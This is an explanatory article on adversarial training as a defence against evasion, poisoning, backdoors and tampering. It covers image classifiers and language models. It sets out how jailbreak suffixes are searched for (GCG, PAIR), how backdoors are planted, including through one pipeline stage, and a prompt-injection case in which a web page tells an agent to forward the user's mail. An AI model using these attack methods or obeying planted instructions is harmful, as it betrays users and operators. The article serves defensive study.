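# Adversarial training against poisoning and evasion, and how its protection depends on what the attacker can reach

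## What adversarial training promises, and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to behave correctly under deliberate attack. At each training step, the developer simulates an attack on the model, then updates the model to give the right answer under that attack. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, whose answers an attacker can often change by altering an image in ways no person would notice, and have since applied it to language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it as one of three classes of defence against altered inputs that have proven resilient. Many other proposed defences failed against stronger attacks.

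Adversarial training protects only against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer simulated. An attacker who can alter the training data, or the numbers stored inside the model, may make changes that the developer never simulated. Judging the defence therefore requires knowing which changes the developer trained against and which parts of the system the attacker can change.

### A network as a chain of layers

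A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the numbers passed on by the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Each layer also has its own numbers, called parameters (most of them weights), which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

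*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole chain as F(x) = f_p(… f_2(f_1(x))), with a separate block of parameters for each of the p stages. This split is practical because when several machines train one large model together, each may hold a different block of consecutive layers, called a pipeline stage, and the machines may belong to people who don't know each other.

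A two-layer network, small enough to check by hand, serves as the example throughout. Its input is x = (1, 0.5). The first layer doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, which gives the activations h = (2, 0.5). The second layer has the weights v = (1, −1). It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, so the score is 1 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A positive score is correct for this input. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which the example leaves out to keep the arithmetic short.)

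The calculation includes nearly everything an attacker might want to alter: two input numbers, two activations, and the weights of both layers. Only the training examples are missing, because they were used earlier to set the weights.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a finished model gives a wrong or forbidden output, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe several cases from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks by people who wore masks or used deepfakes, pictures or videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped,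 masked or blurred the images.

Poisoning means changing training data or training updates so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. The literature distinguishes three kinds of attacker goal.

*Availability poisoning* lowers the model's overall accuracy. An early attack on spam filters poisoned the training data with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Filters trained on this data flagged more legitimate mail as spam.

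*Targeted poisoning* makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without affecting how it classifies the rest. An attacker who controls the training labels can do this easily, because a few mislabeled examples are enough to teach the error. Most researchers therefore study the harder case, in which the attacker can supply examples but someone else labels them.

*Backdoor poisoning* plants a hidden behaviour (the backdoor) in the model, which a particular input pattern (the trigger) activates. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the first attack of this kind. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

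Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe training on a partly poisoned dataset as minimising the sum of two losses, one over the benign examples and one over the poisoned examples. The training procedure works normally and fits the model to both sets. The attacker's share of the data is the poisoning ratio α, the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples. For a backdoor to work, Guo and colleagues require that accuracy on ordinary test data stay close to that of a clean model and that the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger be high.

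A defender who monitors a model's accuracy can usually detect availability poisoning but will learn very little about a well-made backdoor. However, a backdoor attacker normally needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use, in order to present the trigger.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for the input x gets further from the correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

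min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. δ is a change to the input, and S, the perturbation set, contains the changes the developer trains against. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any change in S can cause on one example. E averages that loss over the examples the model will meet, and the outer minimum is over the model's parameters, which the developer chooses to make the average as low as possible. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a budget ε.

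In practice, the developer alternates between the two problems. For each batch of examples, the developer first attacks the current model, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps while staying within S. The developer then performs a normal training update on the attacked examples instead of the originals.

The formula is attractive because it covers a whole class of attacks at once. If the worst loss over S is close to zero, no change in S fools the model, no matter who finds it or how.

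That guarantee depends on the simulated attack finding the true maximum, and there is no general proof that it does. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) compares the method with what a defender wants, which is for the model to correctly label every point within ε of a training example. This amounts to infinitely many constraints. Adversarial training, which Zhu calls a heuristic, checks only finitely many of them. It finds one bad point, adds it to the training data with its correct label, and repeats. Retraining is meant to make the model classify that point correctly, but nothing in the procedure forces it to.

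For sample images from two standard datasets, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients won't do much better than PGD, but concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. The evidence is therefore decent for attackers who search the way the defender searched, but weaker for other attackers.

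### The perturbation can enter elsewhere

Nothing in the min-max idea restricts δ to the input. The same structure works wherever a developer can simulate a change and measure the loss:

- **Inputs:** the loss is L(θ, x + δ, y), as above.
- **Activations:** split the network into a first part f and a second part g. The output becomes g(f(x) + δ), so the change lands between them.
- **Weights:** the loss is L(θ + δ, x, y).
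- **Training examples:** the change acts on the dataset D before training, and the loss is that of whatever model the training procedure then produces from D + δ.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) presents the input and activation versions side by side, and the two objectives differ only in where δ appears. However, a budget ε chosen for inputs may not suit activations. Pixels all vary over a similar range, but each neuron may have its own, so the same ε can be large for some activations and small for others, relative to their ranges. Even in the example network, the first layer doubles one coordinate, so a budget of 0.1 on the input restricts the perturbation differently from a budget of 0.1 on h.

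Poisoning differs from attacks on inputs, activations or weights because the attacker acts before the developer's training procedure computes θ. In the other attacks, θ is already fixed, or the simulation can treat it as fixed. Simulating poisoning faithfully therefore means running training repeatedly inside the maximum. Zhu describes the attacker's side of this as a two-level optimisation problem, and the set of permitted changes can be enormous, since an unrestricted attacker can choose any training set of any size. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training as a defence against evasion, but against availability and targeted poisoning they recommend other measures, such as cleaning the data and controlling access to it.

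The formula gives no guarantee outside the perturbation set S, where adversarial training can either improve or reduce robustness. Casper and colleagues adversarially trained an image classifier against small input changes, then tested it on 18 other types of attack. In most training runs, most of the saved versions were less robust to the new attacks than the model had been before adversarial training. Some versions improved, and earlier work with the same attacks had found that this sort of training could help.

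The phishing pages are another example, because cropping a picture changes many pixels by large amounts, and a model trained only against tiny changes to each pixel has no guarantee against that. Protection at the input also doesn't imply protection in the network's inner layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks still contain sub-networks that small perturbations can fool.

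### Knowledge and reach

An attacker's reach is what the attacker can change, as distinct from the attacker's knowledge, which is what the attacker can read. Vassilev and colleagues also make this distinction, calling reach "capabilities", but descriptions of attacks often blur it.

When a company runs an openly published model on its own servers, an attacker can download the same weights and work out exactly which changes to an input raise the loss. The attacker has full knowledge of the model but very little reach, because they can only send inputs to the company's servers. The reverse can happen in malware detection. Attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures and similar tools label them, and a developer may later train a detector on the collection. These attackers can change the training data even if they know nothing about the model that will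 be trained on it.

The usual terms for attacks describe only how much the attacker knows about the system, not what the attacker can alter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks cover anything in between. The min-max problem already handles the attacker's knowledge fairly well, because its inner maximum uses the model's own gradients, which is about as much information as an attacker can have. It was built for an attacker who can read every weight but change only inputs, and wasn't built for one who knows little but can alter the training data.

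An attacker can also use limited access to learn about a system. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it (a surrogate) and using what they learned from the surrogate against the real system.

### Five levels of reach

The table orders attackers by what they can change. The right-hand column gives the form of adversarial training that simulates the same kind of change.

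| What the attacker can change | A real situation | Matching form of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Someone holds up a picture of another person at an online identity check | Train on the worst inputs within a budget |
| Training data | Someone submits files to a collection that later trains a malware detector | Simulate poisoned examples, and train the model to behave correctly despite them |
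| Some layers during training | One participant's machine holds a block of layers while many machines train a model together | Perturb the activations, or the weights of one block, during training |
| A few stored weights | Someone gains write access to the file that holds a finished model | Perturb a small number of weights during training |
| All weights | Anyone downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it | Tamper-resistance training, which simulates harmful fine-tuning |

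A match in the right-hand column means only that the simulated change is of the same type as the real one. The defence may not have been shown to work, and the evidence for it is uneven.

The situation in the middle row is realistic. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that participants in current decentralised training systems exchange activations and gradients without verification. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in a language model from just one of its four pipeline stages. Neither group tried adversarial training as a defence. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, while Dolatabadi and colleagues put trusted machines between the stages to compare what each participant sends with a running average of past values. The match in that row is therefore inferred from the type of change. It is also loose,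 because a participant can corrupt the activations it sends or rewrite the weights it holds, and training against one of these does not protect against the other.

Casper and colleagues use latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations, because some failures that are hard to provoke through inputs may be easier to provoke there. They hope the resulting model will cope better with unfamiliar inputs and with backdoors, and they state outright that the threat they consider is *not* an attacker with access to the activations. A developer can therefore deliberately choose a perturbation set S that is larger than the attacker's reach, so S alone doesn't show which attacker the developer was worried about.

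An attacker might edit a few stored weights. Guo and colleagues note that some published attacks change weights directly, after training, but they class such scenarios as less common and leave them out of their survey.

Access to all the weights has drawn far more attention, since every open-weight release provides it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds two other routes, leaked models and services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download, though these services give customers less direct control over the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since evaluated 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences, against nine tampering threats.

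A result from Che and colleagues illustrates how much an attacker's reach matters. They trained a language model to forget hazardous biology, using a method that includes latent adversarial training, and the model's score on a test of that knowledge fell from 70% to 32%. The best of five attacks through the input raised the score to 39%, while the best of six attacks that altered activations or weights raised it to 64%.

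## Training against changed inputs

Researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly on image classifiers, against attackers who can change only the input. Most of that work still uses the training loop that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017.

### The PGD training loop

For each batch of training examples, the developer does the following:

1. Add a random change, within the budget ε, to each input.
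2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the model's parameters fixed. For every pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. If a pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs, with their original labels, and update the parameters to lower it.

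In symbols, one attack step is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

where "sign" keeps only the direction for each pixel (+1 or −1) and Π is the projection back into the perturbation set in step 4.

The update in step 6 treats the worst input for the old parameters as fixed, although it may not be the worst for the new ones. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but when Mądry and colleagues used the update, the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

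Their harder test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the researchers set ε to 8 and trained with seven attack steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the same seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Attackers who couldn't read the weights did worse. PGD examples prepared on a separately trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, and examples prepared on a normally trained copy left it at 86.0%.

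The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify images accurately with normal training.

### The example network under attack

The score in the two-layer example network is 2x₁ − x₂, which comes to 1.5 for the input (1, 0.5). An attacker who wants a lower score reduces x₁ and raises x₂. With a budget of 0.2 per coordinate and steps of 0.1, PGD runs as follows (starting from the unaltered input to keep the numbers simple):

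- After one step, the input is (0.9, 0.6) and the score is 1.2.
- After two steps, the input is (0.8, 0.7) and the score is 0.9.
- A third step would reach (0.7, 0.8), but the projection returns the input to (0.8, 0.7), so the score stays at 0.9.

For a linear score like this one, the worst case has a simple formula. If coordinate i has the weight wᵢ, changing it by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. The most damaging change within the budget lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the coordinates gives

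largest loss of score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The input weights here are 2 and −1, so their absolute values sum to 3. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 0.6 points, and the decision flips once 3ε exceeds 1.5, or when the budget ε exceeds 0.5. The sum also helps explain why images are so easy to attack. An image has thousands of pixels, and even if each has a small weight, the weights can add up to a large number.

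Training can reduce that sum by making the model rely on fewer coordinates. If it set the weight on x₂ to zero, the score for this input would rise to 2. A budget of 0.2 could then lower the score by only 0.4, and the decision would hold up to a budget of 1. But the model would ignore x₂ and misclassify any input whose class depends on it. This tradeoff between robustness and ordinary accuracy appears even in a network with two inputs.

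### Norm, budget, steps and loss

The developer has to make four choices before running the loop.

The norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm, used above, is the largest change to any single number, while the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. Under an ℓ₂ budget of ε, the score in the example can fall by at most ε × √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24ε, so the decision can flip only when ε exceeds about 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the ℓ∞ norm.

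Defence is possible only up to a certain budget. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network's accuracy held up to roughly that budget and then dropped sharply. One response is to vary the budget during training. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine networks and draws the strength of the simulated attacks at random, partly to avoid fitting the model to a single budget. The paper leaves a detailed comparison of ranges of attack strength for later work, so it is hard to tell how much the randomness contributed.

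More steps usually find a worse input, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Random starting points partly make up for a short attack, because the same image gets a new starting point each time it comes up in training.

The choice of loss has the most direct effect on accuracy on unchanged inputs. The basic loop trains only on attacked inputs. TRADES, the best-known alternative, uses both the original and the attacked version of each input.

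### Setting the balance with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right but that are within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted change can flip the answer.

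Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no classifier has both low natural error and low robust error. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into short intervals of length ε, and the correct class alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly has a natural error of 0%, but every point is close to a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse, so its robust error is also 50%.

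TRADES trains on a loss with one term for each kind of error. In the version that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out for neural networks, the loss is essentially

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second, p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for the unaltered input, p(x′) is the list for the attacked input, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two lists are, with zero meaning they match. PGD now changes the input to increase the second term. Because the correct label appears only in the first term, the second term rewards consistent predictions even when they are wrong.

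The number β sets the balance. In the example network, turning scores into probabilities with the logistic function gives the correct class 0.82 on the unaltered input and 0.71 after an attack with budget 0.2. The ordinary loss is then 0.201 and the divergence is 0.034. With β = 1, the total is 0.235 and nearly all of it comes from the accuracy term. With β = 5, the total is 0.370, and the robustness term supplies almost half. (Zhang and colleagues write the setting as λ, which works the other way round: a large λ favours accuracy.)

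TRADES improved on plain PGD training. An early version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists the TRADES model at 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, both with the same type of network. TRADES had about two points less ordinary accuracy (84.92% against 87.14%) and was tested with a very slightly smaller attack budget. The robust accuracy scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Zhang and colleagues had reported about 57% for TRADES in their own tests.

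Some of that difference may come from the defence itself. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing tool by an independent researcher, cites 2025 work that found TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Masked gradients no longer point towards harmful changes that still exist, so testing with a gradient-based attack overestimates the model's robustness.

### Why one-step attacks can fail suddenly

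The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the inner loop with a single full-size step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). In the example network, this step finds the exact worst point because the score is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere. One step of 0.2 therefore reaches the same point as two steps of 0.1.

In real networks, the loss is not a linear function of the input. Mądry and colleagues found that when they trained with FGSM at larger budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produced. It did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

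Later versions of one-step training work much better and still need little compute. *Fast is better than free*, a paper from 2020, appears on the early RobustBench list at 43.21%, less than a percentage point below the much slower method of Mądry and colleagues. The remaining danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses partway through training while its loss on the one-step examples stays low. The network has become curved so that one full-size step lands on an input it classifies correctly, while a shorter step or a bent path still finds an error.

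*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast configuration that outperforms the other published fast methods when training succeeds, but collapses in half of its runs. With a safeguard that monitors a statistic during training, all four CIFAR-10 runs finished without a collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four runs is a small sample, since even if each run had an even chance of collapsing, all four would survive about one time in sixteen. The only method in the comparison that scored higher was a multi-step one that needed several times as much computation.

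A developer who uses one-step training should test the model with multi-step PGD after every pass through the data, on images held back from training, and keep the version that does best.

That check is also useful for multi-step training, where a different problem develops more slowly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a network trained with 10-step PGD and tested with 20 steps. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then declined as training continued. Because of this decline, known as robust overfitting, the final version of a model is often not the most robust.

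### What the protection costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with the usual 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Total computation increases further because robust models benefit from being larger and from training on far more data. Their best CIFAR-10 model was trained on about 300 million distinct synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

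The second drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Papers on robust models report the models' accuracy but rarely say what normal training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that comparison for all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table lists the most robust model for each dataset. Its last column gives the average accuracy lost by robust models compared with normally trained models of the same architecture. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

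| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Average ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is very close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues found in early work. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

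Bunzel took the accuracies of the normal models from published papers and model collections instead of retraining them, and found an exact match for only about half of the robust models. Some robust models also had extra training data, which probably raised their ordinary accuracy and made the loss from adversarial training look smaller than it was. The average losses are much larger when the robust models are compared with the best normal model of any architecture, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 18 on ImageNet. That comparison is arguably the relevant one for someone who would otherwise deploy the best available model.

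### What is behind the current scores

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the figures in the table were still the best there when Bunzel compiled them in July 2026. All four leaders use a step described in *MeanSparse* (2024), which a developer inserts into a model after adversarial training. The step blocks small variations around a feature's average value before each activation function, on the idea that an attacker can exploit these variations while the model hardly needs them. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had reached 73.71%, so adversarial training still accounts for nearly all of the score.

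Larger networks and more data explain much of the progress. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 training method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, scored 50.09% on CIFAR-10 with a small network in *Robust Alignment* (2026). RobustBench lists it at 56.17% with a larger network, and at 60.04% with additional training data. Changing the method while keeping the same small network tends to matter much less. In the same *Robust Alignment* comparison, a 2023 method scored 49.40%.

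In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimated how much computing power alone could improve robustness. The best robustness score on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in six years. They found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps normal training, and that some leading results were hard to reproduce exactly.

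Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula to their own training runs. For synthetic training images of ideal quality, the loss is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs (α and β here have nothing to do with the step size or the TRADES setting). Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%. The researchers estimated that getting to human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

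The researchers then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. After three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images, the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now clearly showed something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from the same research group are weak evidence for a claim about human vision, but the result suggests that part of the missing accuracy is a fault in the test, since a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a small picture shows.

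The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of test images under a change that people mostly wouldn't notice. Average accuracy also overstates the protection if the attacker can pick the image, because the attacker needs only one that fails.

### Attacks that differ from the training attack

A model can also fit the attack it trained on too closely, even when the perturbation set stays the same. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of ImageNet models under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, using the same perturbation budget and the same 1,000 images. For eleven of those models, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The choice of attack can also change how the models rank. A model by Chen and colleagues beats a small model by Debenedetti and colleagues under PGD, 48.4% to 46.0%, but loses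 to it under AutoAttack, 42.4% to 43.1%. Attacks designed for a particular defence can lower accuracy further.

Protection against changes limited in one norm often doesn't carry over to another norm, because the two limits allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Under the ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5 if the others stay the same, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which gives a change with an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit. Training under either limit therefore leaves out many of the changes that the other allows.

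Measurements of robustness to different kinds of change are mixed. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, kept considerable accuracy when they attacked it with ℓ₂-bounded PGD. But Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across norms for leading CIFAR-10 models. He also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models against nine types of attack, in which each model's accuracy under its worst attack was lower than random guessing. Talluri's figure needs confirmation because he was the only author and was testing his own tool, but the earlier benchmark also found poor worst-case robustness. A developer who can't predict which kind of change an attacker will make should report the worst result over several kinds as well as the average.

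### Searching for adversarial text

Language models need a different simulated attack from image models, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, as a pixel can. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who controls only the text can change the embeddings only by choosing different tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

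The usual target is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to carry out a request it should refuse. A developer can simulate one by searching for text to add to the request. GCG, a well-known method of this kind, uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. The search goes roughly as follows:

1. Attach a string of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request.
2. Use the gradient at the embeddings to estimate which token swaps would make a harmful answer more likely.
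3. Run the model on many of the promising swaps and keep the best one.
4. Repeat until the model complies or the time runs out.

The developer then trains the model to refuse the request with that suffix attached. Step 3 is necessary because the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. This step also adds a lot of computation. An image attack needs about ten passes through the network, while a text search can need many thousands for a single request. Developers can reduce the computation by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving them a little at each training step, but the strings may become so similar that the model learns to recognise only those.

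### Perturbing the embeddings instead

Another method needs less compute because it skips the search for words. The developer adds a small δ directly to the embeddings and uses PGD as with images, with one forward and one backward pass per step. The perturbation set then includes points that don't correspond to any text. An attacker who can only type can't reach these points, but the developer hopes that a model that withstands them will also withstand real text nearby.

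That hope can fail in the example network. Suppose that (1, 0.5) is the embedding of one token and that the vocabulary also contains a token at (0.4, 0.9). Swapping the first for the second changes the score from 1.5 to −0.1, so the attack succeeds. The swap moves one coordinate by 0.6, so a model could be robust to every embedding change within a budget of 0.2 and still fail on this substitution. Raising the budget to 0.6 would cover the swap, but the model would then have to treat a large region around the token in the same way, including the embeddings of tokens with different meanings.

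Reworded requests are even harder to cover. Talluri summarises PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. It succeeded 60–80% of the time with about 20 queries and no access to the target's weights, though the models tested are now several generations old, so those percentages are out of date. A reworded request may share hardly any tokens with the original, so their embeddings needn't be close. Perturbing activations deeper in the network is another attempt to address this, since differently worded requests may be more alike there.

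A simulated attack's target output matters as well as its search method. Many attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed agreeable phrase. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues, who instead optimised over the range of answers the model might give. Against one defended model, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 50%. A developer who tested that defence only with the usual target would have thought it nearly solved the problem.

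How these defences change with model size is less settled for language models than for image models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks improve when the attacker uses more computation, so testing a fixed attack on a few model sizes supports only limited conclusions. A larger model may look safer only because the attacker's computation didn't grow with it. It is more useful to measure how much extra computation the attacker needs for each unit the defender adds.

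### Wrongly refused requests

For a language model, the equivalent of lost accuracy is refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, just as the classifier that always answers "positive" can't be made worse by an attack. Adversarial training on harmful requests alone pushes the model toward refusing everything, because refusing is always the right answer in the training data.

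Developers therefore add a second term, much as in TRADES:

average worst-case loss on harmful requests, where the correct answer is a refusal
+ μ × average loss on harmless requests, where the correct answer is a normal reply

A larger μ helps keep the model useful but usually makes it less robust. The harmless requests need to include some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Otherwise the model can satisfy both terms by refusing any request with an alarming word, and a test that uses only ordinary questions won't reveal this.

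### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on models that read material from other people. For example, a user might ask an agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) to summarise a web page where an attacker has placed an instruction to forward the user's mail. The attacker can change only part of the input, but can write anything there.

To train a model against planted instructions, a developer takes a normal task, adds an instruction to the document or tool result, and searches for a wording that makes the model obey. The developer then trains the model to respond as it should have if the instruction had not been there. Refusing the task would be safe, but it would let an attacker stop the model from working by planting text on a page.

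A planted instruction is not limited to a small perturbation budget. It can be long or short, in any language, and disguised as a message from the user or as part of the task, so any training set covers a tiny sample of the possibilities. The same words can also be legitimate in one task and an attack in another. If the user says "do everything on this list", the agent has to follow instructions in a document, and a model trained to ignore all such instructions will fail.

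To judge adversarial training on an agent, a developer needs to measure the attack success rate, the share of tasks completed with and without an attack, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent refuses, each before and after the training. A fall in the attack success rate is hard to interpret without the other measurements. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Talluri describes, has 97 tasks and 629 injection tests. GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks normally and 45% under prompt injection. This drop doesn't by itself mean that the attacks succeeded, since the agent may have stopped or become confused. GPT-4o has long been superseded, so these figures serve only as a historical baseline.

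## Training against poisoned examples

Developers can use adversarial training against both availability poisoning and targeted poisoning. They run the ordinary PGD loop on the suspect data to limit the general loss of accuracy that availability poisoning causes. To protect individual images from targeted poisoning, they craft their own poisons during training and teach the model to resist them.

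### A bound on the damage

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy by making small changes to correctly labelled training images, and a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. The "attacker" may also be someone who alters their own photos before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call such data unlearnable.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that ordinary adversarial training limits the damage. Let x be a clean training input, x̂ its poisoned version and y the label of both, and suppose the attacker moved the input by at most ε. The argument is short:

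1. If x̂ is within ε of x, then x is also within ε of x̂.
2. Adversarial training looks for the worst point within ε of x̂. The clean input x is one of the points in that region, so its loss can't be higher than the loss at the worst point: L(θ, x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x̂ + δ, y).
3. Averaging both sides over all the examples gives

clean risk ≤ adversarial risk on the poisoned data

where "risk" means average loss. By lowering the right-hand side, the developer lowers a ceiling on the loss that matters, without ever seeing the clean data.

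In the example network, suppose the attacker moves the input (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.3), which raises the score from 1.5 to 2.1 and makes the example look easier than it is. The worst point within 0.2 of the poisoned input is (1, 0.5), so the simulated attack recovers the original exactly. If the attacker instead moves the input to (0.8, 0.7), the worst point is (0.6, 0.9), with a score of 0.3. The logistic loss there is 0.554, compared with 0.201 on the clean input, so the bound still holds but is much looser.

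The inequality holds for any parameters θ, however the attacker chose the changes and whether or not the attacker knew about the defence. It requires that the poisoned example keep its correct label and that the training budget be at least as large as the poison budget (the limit on the attacker's changes), measured in the same norm. If the training budget is smaller, the clean input may lie outside the region that the developer trains on, and the bound no longer applies. A training budget larger than the poison budget keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

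The bound also applies to the average loss over all the data the model might be given, but the developer can only lower the loss on a finite training set, using an attack that may miss the worst point. Tao and colleagues accept that the defence depends on the model generalising well.

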